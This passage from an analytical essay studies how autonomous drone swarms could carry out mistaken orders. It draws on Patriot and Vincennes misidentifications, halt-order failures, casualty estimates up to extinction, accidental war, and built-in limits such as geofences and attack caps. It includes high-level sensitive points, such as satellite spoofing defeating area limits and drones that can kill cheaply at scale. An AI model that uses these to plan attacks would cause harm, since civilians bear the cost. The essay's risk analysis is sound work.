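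The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace and might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement. Waiting a little longer could have prevented the deaths, because the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

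Their training had a sound reason, because a crew that paused to doubt a real missile might have lost the soldiers it was there to protect. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of those missiles caused any damage or deaths. But the board also found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged.

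With that many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate system produces a dangerous share of false alarms. Suppose a Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile on one mission in 10,000. Over 41,000 missions, that makes about four false alarms, alongside nine real missiles. Nearly a third of the alarms would be false, although the system would have judged 99.99 per cent of the friendly missions correctly. A crew that trusted every alarm because of that accuracy would overlook how many alarms were false. The same arithmetic applies to a swarm searching roads where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones.

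In the second fatal shooting, the operator approved the attack despite having information showing that the target was not a missile, according to Lewis (2018) in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the research organisation CNA. Lewis writes that the Patriot system had mistaken a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and recommended it as a target. On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Lewis calls the operator's decision overconfidence in the system. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds a plausible reason. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

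These cases show that trained people sometimes accept a wrong recommendation. Nobody can calculate how often from the board's public summary, because it does not count the false alarms that crews rejected. Longo cites one scholar's argument that rules requiring human approval may encourage people to approve requests without considering them, and move responsibility from the designers to the operator. The board still recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. That seems right, as long as the operators also get the time, information and training to use it.

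### Deciding

The USS *Vincennes* had far more people available to question a mistake than a Patriot battery did. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's recordings to reconstruct the seven minutes and five seconds between when the ship first detected the airliner and when its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Throughout, Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his ship's guns had failed.

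Several people could have prevented the shooting:

- One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else challenged the report that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.
- A petty officer who tracked aircraft kept announcing that it was descending and speeding up, though his own console would have shown it climbing.
- The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the console directly in front of him. He passed on the petty officer's report instead, and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them."
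- Rogers himself had turned his attention and his large display to the gunboats, so he depended on what his adviser told him.

Medical officers who examined the crew's behaviour suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects facts that do not fit. Inexperience may also have contributed. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and the less experienced replacement was not an effective second check.

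The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Both men judged the captain's decision reasonable, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. They were assessing officers of their own armed forces, so the timings deserve more confidence than the verdict. The inquiry faulted only the adviser for failing to verify his information. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named him as Commander Lustig. During the review, the Secretary of Defense had Crist's letter of censure to him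 withdrawn.

Rogers commanded "by negation", a naval practice in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. This put him in much the same position as a person on the loop of an autonomous weapon. He intervened once, holding off when his adviser asked to fire at a range of 20 miles. The extra time did not help, because nobody used it to check the aircraft's altitude.

Unlike Rogers and the Patriot crews, who believed they would die if they waited, a drone supervisor might be sitting safely a hundred kilometres from Area 14. But her own side's soldiers might still depend on the attack, and she will rarely be certain that the order is wrong. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that it is, halting makes sense when a wrong attack would do more than four times as much harm as interrupting a right one. If she saw buses on her screen, most people would say the harm would be that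 much greater. She may still hesitate if an earlier false alarm led to soldiers' deaths or earned her a reprimand.

Her authority to halt the attack may also be unclear. She may have a halt button but need the commander's consent to press it, or two headquarters may share the drones and each expect the other to act. Longo describes operators who remain formally responsible for a system after losing the practical means to interrupt it. When something goes wrong, they tend to be blamed because they were nearest to it. An operator in this position has a motive to protect herself by asking permission, which adds minutes. An army that allowed her to halt first and investigate afterwards could save much of the time spent understanding the problem and deciding what to do, but it would have to accept some needless halts.

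### Getting the halt order through

Armies want drones that can keep fighting when jammed, but this ability also makes them harder to stop. According to *GURU*, another DARPA programme had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft and ran some trials without communications or satellite navigation. A drone that can finish its mission in such conditions operates normally without contact from headquarters, so it would not break off an attack just because a halt order failed to arrive.

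Repeating the order to stop helps only if whatever blocks it changes between attempts. Suppose jamming is random, and each transmission reaches 70 per cent of the drones that have not yet received the order. After one attempt, 300 of 1,000 drones are still attacking, and after five, only two or three. But if 100 of the drones have flown behind a ridge that blocks every signal, none of the five attempts will reach them. They will keep attacking until they have all struck, their batteries run out, or their permission to attack expires, if it has an end time. Even a drone within range may get the order too late if it has begun its final dive.

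Security checks can also block a genuine halt order. An enemy who could forge the order could disarm the whole army, so the drones have to verify it, usually with secret codes. A drone that has missed a change of codes may reject a genuine order as fake. Military units sometimes lack the codes they need. The British inquiry found that the Patriot battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that might have saved the Tornado, perhaps because of its poor link to headquarters. Designers could make the drones easier to halt than to launch, but this would also make it easier for the enemy to switch them off.

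### Soldiers who refuse

A soldier standing in Area 14 could get through all four parts of the delay in a few seconds. He would see the bus, realise that the order made no sense, decide to hold his fire, and stop without needing a radio. Machines cannot do the same unless their designers build in that ability.

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse an order that is obviously unlawful, such as an order to shoot people who plainly pose no threat. A case from Israel in 1956 shows how much difference refusal can make. Border police had orders to shoot anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages. The authorities had brought the curfew forward that afternoon, and villagers working in the fields did not know. At Kafr Qasim, police shot nearly fifty people as they came home from work. In the neighbouring villages, most officers under the same order let people pass. An Israeli court later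 convicted several of the men who had obeyed.

The curfew order was deliberately harsh, not a command error. But it went to many units at once and applied to people who had done nothing wrong. It caused a massacre in one village instead of eight because officers responded to it differently. Identical drones enforcing the curfew would have treated every village as the police treated Kafr Qasim.

Soldiers' refusal to take part can be a weak check on a massacre. In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, and several said afterwards that they had been following orders. A few soldiers refused to shoot. A helicopter crew landed between the troops and some of the villagers, but could rescue only a few people. Scharre acknowledges that people commit atrocities in war as well as make mistakes. Lewis adds that a soldier can choose to commit a war crime,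 whereas current autonomous systems cannot because they have no will of their own.

Drones do not take revenge for a dead friend, which is a serious point in their favour when comparing how many civilians each force would kill over a whole war. It matters less for command errors, where the harm comes from obedience. Soldiers may also find it easier to question a mistake than to defy a murderous commander, since the commander who typed 14 by mistake would want to be corrected.

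Designers could write software that blocks certain orders, such as an attack on an area listed as a refuge for civilians. A superior officer could not intimidate it. But it would block only the kinds of order its designers had thought of, and every drone would carry out any kind they had overlooked. An army might also switch the feature off if it blocked correct orders in battle.

### Planning and approval before the attack

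Lewis argues that critics of autonomous weapons focus too narrowly on the moment of firing. Armed forces control violence through a much longer process, which includes the commander's stated aims, planning, rules of engagement, target approval, training, weapons testing and law. He writes that because every attack takes place within that process, there is "no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon". He considers the commonly feared risks low, but takes several other risks of AI in war seriously.

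Lewis's best evidence comes from Afghanistan. When civilian deaths were undermining the international mission there, General Stanley McChrystal made protecting civilians a stated priority. Planners looked for alternatives to heavy weapons, placed snipers in advance, and spent more time learning what normal daily life looked like in an area. The number of civilians killed by international forces fell. Lewis thinks a key reason was that planners had made some decisions earlier, with more time, so soldiers had fewer to make under pressure. The crews of the Patriot and the *Vincennes* would surely have benefited from that. The Afghan experience also suggests that a person at the trigger is not always the best safeguard.

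One order for thousands of attacks could even improve the planning. Checking 1,000 separate attacks for ten minutes each would take staff about 167 hours. In a tenth of that time, they could examine a single order covering all of them for nearly 17 hours. They could compare the area with evacuation records, ask a second team to look for mistakes, and telephone someone who lived nearby.

But planning can't catch mistakes or changes that happen after it ends. The staff could have spent 17 hours approving an attack on Area 41, and the commander could then have typed 14 by mistake. A convoy of refugees could also have entered the area an hour after the staff finished. In Afghanistan, the soldiers who carried out the plans could still notice that something had changed. An autonomous army keeps the checks that people make once for each order, such as target approval and legal review, but loses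 the check that a person makes at each attack. The people making the remaining checks then have to judge thousands of attacks correctly at once.

Lewis observes that communication often breaks down in military operations, usually without serious results, because people keep talking and sort out their differences over time. An autonomous system that operates with little contact may not allow time for this. He also warns that there may be no operator to override the system when its information is contradictory, or consistent but wrong. He thinks armies can reduce these risks through better testing, training and procedures. They probably can, but his general argument depends on them doing so.

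Whether the process survives therefore depends largely on what armies do with the time automation saves. They could use it to check each order more thoroughly, but the strike on the school in Minab, which followed deep cuts to Central Command's civilian-protection team, suggests that they may attack more targets instead.

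## How many people could be killed

Published estimates of the harm drone armies could do range from an attack on one town to human extinction. A wrong order could kill hundreds or thousands of people in one place, and the war in Ukraine provides some data for judging that. Killing a million or more people across several regions, which Maas and colleagues would call a global catastrophe, would take a far larger attack or a war set off by the wrong order. Extinction would require the machines to find almost every living person. Estimates for these two larger scales come only from calculations that depend heavily on their assumptions.

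### Hundreds or thousands in one place

United Nations monitors in Ukraine count only the civilian deaths they can verify. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). That is about ten deaths a month, and the rate has since risen sharply. These drones killed 64 civilians in May 2026, according to UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), and 68 in October, according to a Bulgarian news report on the UN's figures, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026).

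Long-range missiles and drones killed 177 people in Ukraine in October. All weapons together killed at least 372 civilians that month, about twice the 183 killed the previous October, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) puts the total since February 2022 at 17,994.

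These are minimum figures. Russian authorities claimed that at least 149 more people died in October in Russia and the territory it occupies, but the monitors could not check most of those claims. The figures also come mainly from intentional attacks, so they are evidence of what drones do to civilians but don't measure how often an order goes wrong.

Death tolls from single attacks have been far lower than the monthly totals. In May 2026, one or more weapons hit an educational complex in occupied Starobilsk and killed 21 civilians, according to UN News (2026). In early December, three days of large daytime attacks on Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia reportedly killed at least 33 people, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026). Missiles and a glide bomb caused some of those deaths.

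Russia's largest attacks have each used more than 500 missiles and long-range drones (UN Ukraine, 2025). Yet long-range weapons killed 548 civilians from January to October 2025, according to *Ukraine war* (2025), a repost of a UN release. If Russia launched 20,000 of these weapons in that time, a guess based on its monthly drone production, it launched about 36 for each civilian killed. Defenders shot many of them down, people took shelter, and many of the weapons were aimed at power stations.

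Area 14 would have none of that protection. Its roads are full, nobody has warned the drivers, and no army is guarding them. In the October figures, about 15 per cent of the 448 civilians killed or injured by short-range drones died. If each strike in Area 14 killed or injured two people and the same share died, there would be 0.3 deaths per strike. Some drones would also fail to strike anything. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets, though he does not name the types.

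| Drones sent | Share that strike | Deaths per strike | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 per cent | 0.3 | 75 |
| 1,000 | All | 0.3 | 300 |
| 1,000 | All | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 25 per cent | 0.3 | 750 |
| 10,000 | All | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | All | 1 | 10,000 |

The 25 per cent rate is probably too low for Area 14, because drones at the front have to get past jammers, guns and nets. A strike on a full bus could also kill dozens. But drivers would abandon their cars, and 10,000 drones might not find 10,000 vehicles. The highest figure in the table is a little over half the number of civilian deaths the UN has verified in almost five years of war in Ukraine. One-way attack drones could kill that many people in about an hour if nobody stopped them.

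### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Much of the argument about larger numbers began with the film *Slaughterbots*. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, released it in November 2017, and Russell presented it at the UN weapons talks in Geneva. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise and kill their victims, and a fictional manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of drones can wipe out half a city.

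Killing half of a city of a million people for $25 million would mean spending $50 per death. Ukrainian industry's lowest price estimate for a drone that can attack as part of a swarm is $2,000, so $25 million would buy 12,500 of them. That would be enough to carry out a massacre, but not to kill half of a large city.

Scharre published a rebuttal in December. Its opening, on the website of his think tank as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), praises the film as propaganda but calls it "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in it:

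- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film.

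Russell replied in January 2018 with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their argument that a few people can launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of weapons that need no individual supervision. They also pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed for use against people, was already in mass production. According to Turchin, they added that states have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain many drones. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports Russell's similar claim that one person could kill many thousands with tiny robots.

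Russell and his colleagues are right that autonomy lets an army launch more drones than it has pilots. This also means that more drones can follow a wrong order. But "unlimited" is too strong, because somebody still has to pay for the drones, store them and get them close to their victims.

Scharre's objections are less reassuring about accidents than about terrorism. His last two assumptions don't matter if the drones belong to an army, and even an army that bought drones to fight tanks could mistakenly send them to the wrong town. His point about defences is stronger. Choussat notes that Ukraine has hung nets, a defence similar to chicken wire, over miles of road. But people put up nets where they expect an attack, and a mistaken attack could come anywhere.

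About three years after the film, a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* wrote that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, so they were probably not that easy to make or that useful. The drones armies have since bought in the largest numbers are bigger than those in the film, and people pilot most of them.

### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

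Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in uncrewed systems, goes further than most and argues that governments should officially class some swarms as weapons of mass destruction. His article for the Modern War Institute at West Point covers armed, fully autonomous swarms, which move and choose targets by themselves.

The harm can grow with the number of drones. Whether a government sets the threshold for mass destruction at 1,000 casualties or 2,000, a large enough swarm could pass it. Kallenborn cites the growth of flying displays by Intel, the chip maker, from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 two years later. If all 2,018 had carried bombs, he writes, they could certainly have caused mass casualties.

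Kallenborn's other reason is that such swarms cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A person can't control thousands of drones one by one, so a very large swarm has to choose its own targets. That is hard even when the target is a soldier in uniform, because the soldier may be wounded. Kallenborn thought reliable discrimination might need nearly human intelligence, which he did not expect soon, if ever. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote, so this part of his case may be weaker now.

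He acknowledges that "weapon of mass destruction" has no single definition, and one review found twenty in use within the US government alone. He also accepts that defences could greatly reduce the harm and that there is little experience to judge by. His closest example is an attack by Syrian rebels on a Russian base in January 2018. He says the attack involved ten drones, while Turchin says 31, and the two sides made incompatible claims about the damage.

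A common objection to Kallenborn's first reason is that it would apply to almost any weapon, since enough rifles or artillery shells could also kill more than 2,000 people. He would answer that ordinary weapons face many limits on their size and effect, while swarms face few. This is partly convincing, because thousands of rifles need thousands of people to fire them, whereas a swarm needs only a few. But artillery has also killed on a huge scale with rather small crews, and it is not classed with nuclear weapons.

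His second reason seems weaker, because he calls swarms "inherently" unable to tell military targets from civilian ones but then concedes that this is easier at sea, where warships look different from civilian vessels and no trees block the view. Some people see precision as the main benefit of drones. One commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a version of Choussat's essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a drone can hit a fighter without harming the civilian beside him, and that its operator can take time to look because he is not in danger.

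Better recognition would help only with some command errors. Drones that could tell a family car from an army truck would spare the families in Area 14 if their order covered only army trucks. But the order in that example covered any moving vehicle, so the drones could identify every car correctly and still attack it.

Classifying these swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have some legal effect, but it would not change how many people a wrong order could kill. Kallenborn points out that treaties already restrict such weapons on the seabed and in outer space, and he wants governments to apply those treaties to the swarms.

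### Cities under attack

Choussat argued in July 2026 that drones capable of killing civilians on a large scale need hardly any new technology. On a battlefield, a drone has to avoid its own side's soldiers, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, which for now usually takes a human pilot. An attacker who does not care whom he kills needs few of these skills. Choussat thinks such weapons will probably become cheap and widespread, perhaps in five years or perhaps in fifteen.

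He also expects defences to fail over large areas. Jamming radio links doesn't stop drones controlled entirely by onboard computers. Interceptors can cost more than the drones they destroy, and small drones are hard to see among buildings. Electromagnetic weapons can burn out a drone's electronics, but walls block much of the effect. He thinks the worst period might come after the first attack, because drones that remained in a city would keep rescuers and food away for weeks.

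Choussat is writing about deliberate attacks by hostile states and terrorists, and much of the discussion on LessWrong concerns their motives and abilities. Commenters replied that such attackers already have cheaper ways to kill, that terrorist groups rarely have the engineers or the secrecy to run such a project, and that states might keep these weapons mainly to deter an invasion. One wrote, without giving a source, that only one of the thousands of long-range drones fired at Israel in a year had really succeeded. Another asked what was new, since people already understood that drones could kill on this scale. Choussat answered in *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* that many security officials accept the idea without working out what would follow from it. Turchin commented that he had reached mostly the same conclusions eight years earlier.

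The objections about terrorists mostly don't apply to a command error, because an army already has the engineers, money and drones.

One commenter expected the difficulty of identifying targets to remain a critical limit, because armies nearly always want to spare some of the people in an area. This is a good reason to think most states will prefer drones that can tell targets from other people. But a reply, apparently by Choussat, warned that simpler sensors and less computing power will always be cheaper. If the saving is large, states may compete to build drones that cannot recognise civilians. A mistaken order to those drones would do more harm than the same order to drones that can, even if the army never planned to attack civilians.

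The number of deaths also depends on how long the drones remain dangerous. If the drones over Area 14 attacked for an hour and then ran out of power, ambulances could reach the injured, but if some landed and waited for more vehicles, ambulances would be targets too. In October, short-range drones in Ukraine injured more than five civilians for each one they killed, and many injured people survive only because someone takes them to a hospital. Deaths could therefore continue after the last planned attack, as they do in places where soldiers have left landmines.

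### A million deaths across several regions

Maas and colleagues concluded that drone swarms probably could not kill a million people in the near future. They based this mainly on cost and production.

Maas and colleagues base their cost comparison on an estimate by Aguirre. If each drone costs $100, half the drones succeed and delivery doubles the total cost, then causing 100,000 casualties would require 200,000 drones and $40 million. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues infer that swarms are probably less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They add that a state might still prefer drones because the materials are easier to get.

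This comparison with nuclear warheads helps explain why a government might not build a swarm to destroy cities, but it is less relevant to accidents. A government that wanted a million drones to fight an enemy army would not compare them with warheads, and it could still send them to the wrong place by mistake.

Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the next ten years. By comparison, about five million consumer drones were sold in 2020. Maas and colleagues wrote that if all the factories making consumer drones switched to weapons, attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe might become possible, but the military market was still small.

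Ukraine expected two million FPV drones to enter use in 2025, a thousand times as many as Janes had forecast for the whole world over a decade. The forecast probably covered larger military aircraft and may have been reasonable for those, but it is now a poor guide to how many drones a country at war can make. Maas and colleagues had noted that states might greatly increase production if they expected to fight an equal opponent, and that in 2020 the US Navy had discussed "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

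A rough calculation shows that the production argument has weakened. Under the most cautious assumptions in the earlier table, where a quarter of the drones strike and each strike causes 0.3 deaths, killing a million people would take about 13 million drones. At $2,000 each, they would cost about $27 billion. A large state at war could afford that, and Ukraine's 2025 figure is already about a seventh of the 13 million drones needed.

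It is much harder to see how one mistake could send 13 million drones against civilians. Armies keep most of their drones in depots or with frontline units, and crews have to carry them forward and launch them. Small drones cannot fly far, so only those near a town could attack it. The swarms with the best evidence of combat use have had three to eight drones. Maas and colleagues' conclusion still looks right, though more because of delivery, which they mention only briefly, than because of production.

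### Extinction

In 2018, Turchin estimated the cost of killing everyone with drones. In a deliberately simple first model, he rounds the world's population up to ten billion, assumes that each drone kills one person, and uses the $30 price of the cheapest camera drone he could find on the shopping site Alibaba. The total is $300 billion. He thinks a great power might pay at most about $100 billion for such a weapon, so by his figures it was too expensive.

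The price would have to fall to $10 for the drones to fit that budget. Turchin thought it could fall to about $1.30 if production rose a thousandfold. This implies that costs drop by about 18 per cent each time production doubles, which is plausible for many goods. But he started from a projection that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, while Maas and colleagues put the 2020 figure at about five million. He also wrote that technology could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, but armies are now buying millions.

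Rounding up the population makes the attack look slightly harder than it would be, but perfect delivery and the price of a toy make it look far easier:

| Assumption changed | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (Turchin's model) | 10 billion | $300 billion |
| The population is 8 billion | 8 billion | $240 billion |
| Only a quarter of the drones reach a victim | 40 billion | $1.2 trillion |
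| Each drone costs $2,000 | 10 billion | $20 trillion |
| A quarter reach a victim, and each costs $2,000 | 40 billion | $80 trillion |

The last figure is more than half of the world economy's annual output. Turchin knew that his model left out defences, motives and practical difficulties. He noted, for example, that a small drone's battery lasts about ten minutes, enough to fly one or two kilometres, so transporting the drones to their victims would cost more than the drones themselves. A single drone could also kill several people, which would reduce the total cost, but Maas and colleagues point out that ammunition production would then become the limit.

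Turchin considers human extinction possible only under special conditions. Drones would have to cost less than $10, and perhaps less than $1. They would need a range of more than a thousand kilometres, maybe with the help of larger drones, and enough of them would have to get past defences to outnumber the people those defences protect. Very advanced AI would have to arrive late, or it would transform the world before anyone built such a force. Great powers would also have to be in a conflict intense enough to make them build swarms as strategic weapons.

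According to Turchin, the Soviet Union built about 100 times as many nuclear weapons during the Cold War as it needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because it expected to lose most of them in a first strike. Drone armies could grow beyond any sensible need for the same reason. Turchin warns that states might later use such a force by accident against unintended targets.

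Turchin puts the chance of extinction through a delay in advanced AI, very large stockpiles of drones, and an accidental command to attack all humans at about 1 per cent. He gives no calculation or time period, so the figure is better read as a judgement than a measurement. If four independent conditions each had a one in three chance, the chance of all four would be about 1.2 per cent. One in three seems high for several of his conditions, especially the one requiring drones that cost a few dollars and can cross a continent.

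To kill everyone, an accidental command would have to apply to every person in every country, with no end time, which is a much more unusual mistake than typing 14 instead of 41. The drones would also have to keep working for months or years while survivors tried to destroy them, and some people would be on submarines or remote islands. Turchin concludes that drones alone are unlikely to cause extinction, and that humanity could survive even if they killed nine people in ten. He thinks they are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

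### When an accident starts a war

A local accident could also cause a global catastrophe by starting a war. The accident might kill a thousand people, but if the attacked state believed it was deliberate and struck back, the war that followed could kill far more.

Suppose a commander wants to attack an area near Aleppo, and her software swaps the latitude and longitude. A thousand drones fly to a point near Osmaniye in Turkey, which belongs to NATO. NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Turkish officers would see the drones spread out over the roads, divide up the targets, and replace the ones that defenders shot down. The attack would look well planned because the swarm would be working exactly as designed. The commander's government might call within minutes to say that it was a mistake, but the drones would still be attacking. Turkey would have to decide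 whether to believe the call or bomb the launch sites before more drones took off.

Turchin describes other ways drones could worsen such a crisis. A state can use them anonymously or make an attack look like someone else's, so the victims may blame the wrong country. There is no clear line between a small drone war and a large one, which makes it easy to escalate gradually. And a nuclear power that feared that drones might destroy its nuclear weapons could decide to act first.

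Nuclear weapons would increase the number of deaths most. Maas and colleagues think that military AI has significantly greater potential to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through swarms, and note that one modern nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The Nation's *When AI and Robotics Combine* reports that some analysts fear AI in weapons could start a nuclear war unintentionally. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest essay in IEEE Spectrum, also says the danger is war itself, not a machine that turns against humanity. These warnings do not establish how likely such a war is.

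Bogosian, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that he knows of no reason to expect autonomous weapons to make tense situations less stable. Past accidents give him some support. The *Vincennes* killed 290 people on an Iranian airliner, Iran killed 176 on a Ukrainian one, and India accidentally sent a missile into Pakistan, yet none of these accidents led to a larger war. Drones might even make crises less dangerous, because a state can shoot them down without leaving the other side with dead soldiers to avenge.

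Those accidents, however, were over almost at once. Each involved one or two missiles, and the BrahMos was unarmed and killed nobody. A government would find it harder to explain a thousand attacks spread over an hour, and harder still if both sides' drones had standing permission to fire at launch sites, because the drones might exchange several rounds of attacks before anyone in either capital understood what was happening.

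Even a small chance of war could account for most of the expected deaths. If a mistaken attack kills 1,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a million, the risk of war adds an average of 10,000 deaths per accident, ten times as many as the attack itself. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it adds 1,000. Nobody knows the real probability, and it would depend heavily on where the attack happened. A thousand drones would be far more likely to start a war near the border of a nuclear power than deep inside a country that was already fighting.

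## Limits built into the machines

The drones in the mistaken attack on Osmaniye would not have reached Turkey if every one had been programmed with a boundary at the Syrian border that it could not cross. Designers can limit where a drone may go, how long it may operate, what it may attack and how many attacks it may make. These limits work even if nobody notices the mistake and no halt order gets through.

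A limit protects against a mistaken order only if it comes from a different source than the order. If the software copies the permitted area from the target area on the commander's screen, typing 14 both orders the attack on Area 14 and permits it. If the officers who planned the evacuation had marked Area 14 as forbidden weeks earlier, the drones would have rejected the commander's order.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, an analyst for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argues that autonomous systems need fail-safes because they lack a general frame of reference for judging faulty data. He was writing mainly about hacking and deception, but the same limitation applies when an operator makes a typing mistake.

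### Area and time

An area limit prevents only the mistakes that would send drones across its boundary. A boundary around the whole war zone would prevent the attack on Osmaniye, but it would let the drones into Area 41 and Area 14. To protect the families in Area 14, someone has to draw a smaller boundary around them and redraw it when they move.

The drone also needs room to turn. If it flies at 20 metres a second, takes five seconds to turn back and its position estimate may be off by 100 metres, it has to start turning 200 metres before the edge. In a square area two kilometres across, a 200-metre strip along each side covers 36 per cent of the ground. A commander who knew there were tanks in that strip would be tempted to shrink the margin or draw the boundary too wide.

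An area limit fails if the drone gets its position wrong. An enemy can broadcast false satellite signals that make a drone over Area 14 calculate that it is over Area 41 and attack. In Ukraine, Russian jammers have made drones veer off course or fall from the sky, according to Fortune (2025). An area limit cannot keep a drone inside the boundary once it has lost control of its flight. The map may also be wrong. If planners had drawn permitted areas from the American target database, the school in Minab would have been inside one.

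A time limit can shorten an attack. In the earlier example, 1,000 one-way attack drones over Area 14 made 100 attacks every six minutes. A limit of 15 minutes after arrival would stop them at 250 attacks, but a two-hour limit would prevent none, because all the drones would be used within an hour. The two-hour limit would still have helped with the old order for Area 41, which remained in force when the inhabitants came home ten days later.

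*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for CNA, lists 565 questions, in 13 groups, that an armed force should ask about the risks of an autonomous system. One group covers a mission's duration and geographic extent, because the assumptions behind its risk assessment may no longer hold if the mission lasts too long or spreads too far.

A time limit can fail because of a clock mistake, such as confusing local time with Zulu time. A timer that counts from launch avoids that problem, though it might reset if the drone's computer restarts. A small drone's battery life is a more dependable limit, since nobody can enter it incorrectly. But a drone that can land, switch off its motors and wait for traffic could remain dangerous for much longer than it can fly.

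### Targets, attacks and disarming

Limiting drones to certain types of target reduces the share of people and vehicles in an area that they will attack. On the river road, the wide reading of the commander's order exposed 180 civilian trucks to attack. If the drones could attack only tanks, they would spare most of those trucks even if their software misidentified some. At an error rate of one truck in fifty, they would attack about four and spare the rest.

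Repeated looks at the same truck can give drones more chances to mistake it for a tank. If each look had a one in fifty chance of this mistake and the looks were independent, ten looks would give an 18 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The real figure could be lower, because drones with identical software may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. Designers can reduce the danger by requiring several sightings to agree, but that helps little against a mistake that all the drones share.

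The software also recognizes targets less reliably in places unlike those it was trained for. Andreas Hellander, who runs the Swedish drone software company Scaleout Systems, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. The limit on target types could therefore weaken when fighting moves into a place with more civilians.

Limiting the number of attacks caps the damage but does not make any single attack more accurate. The commander on the river road expected about 20 targets. If the force had to stop after 20 attacks and picked its targets at random from the 200 vehicles covered by the wide reading, it would hit about 18 civilian trucks instead of 180.

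Drones that share a limit of 20 attacks have to keep a common count, which is difficult if jamming splits the swarm. Two halves that cannot communicate might each make 20 attacks. Designers can prevent this by giving each of 20 drones permission for one attack before launch. Crashes may reduce the total to 18 or 19, but it can never exceed 20. A counter can also fail, as the one in Knight Capital's trading program did.

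Automatic disarming prevents a drone's explosive charge from going off once the drone has passed a limit. It reduces the harm from drones that can no longer steer, and from unexploded drones that farmers or children find after the battle. A falling drone can still injure someone, but far less badly than an explosion would.

Disarming often depends on the same position data and clock as the other limits, so a false position could leave a drone armed over a town or disarm it over a tank. Civilians are safer if a missing signal leaves the charge disarmed, but soldiers who need the weapon to work may prefer that it stay armed.

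### The Swedish test

A test in Sweden shows how much these limits depend on what people enter. In January 2026, a cheap attack drone from the arms company BAE Systems Bofors, running Scaleout's software, searched an area, ranked the targets, and dropped an explosive on an armoured engineering vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. The drone didn't need to communicate with anyone, though a pilot was ready to take over.

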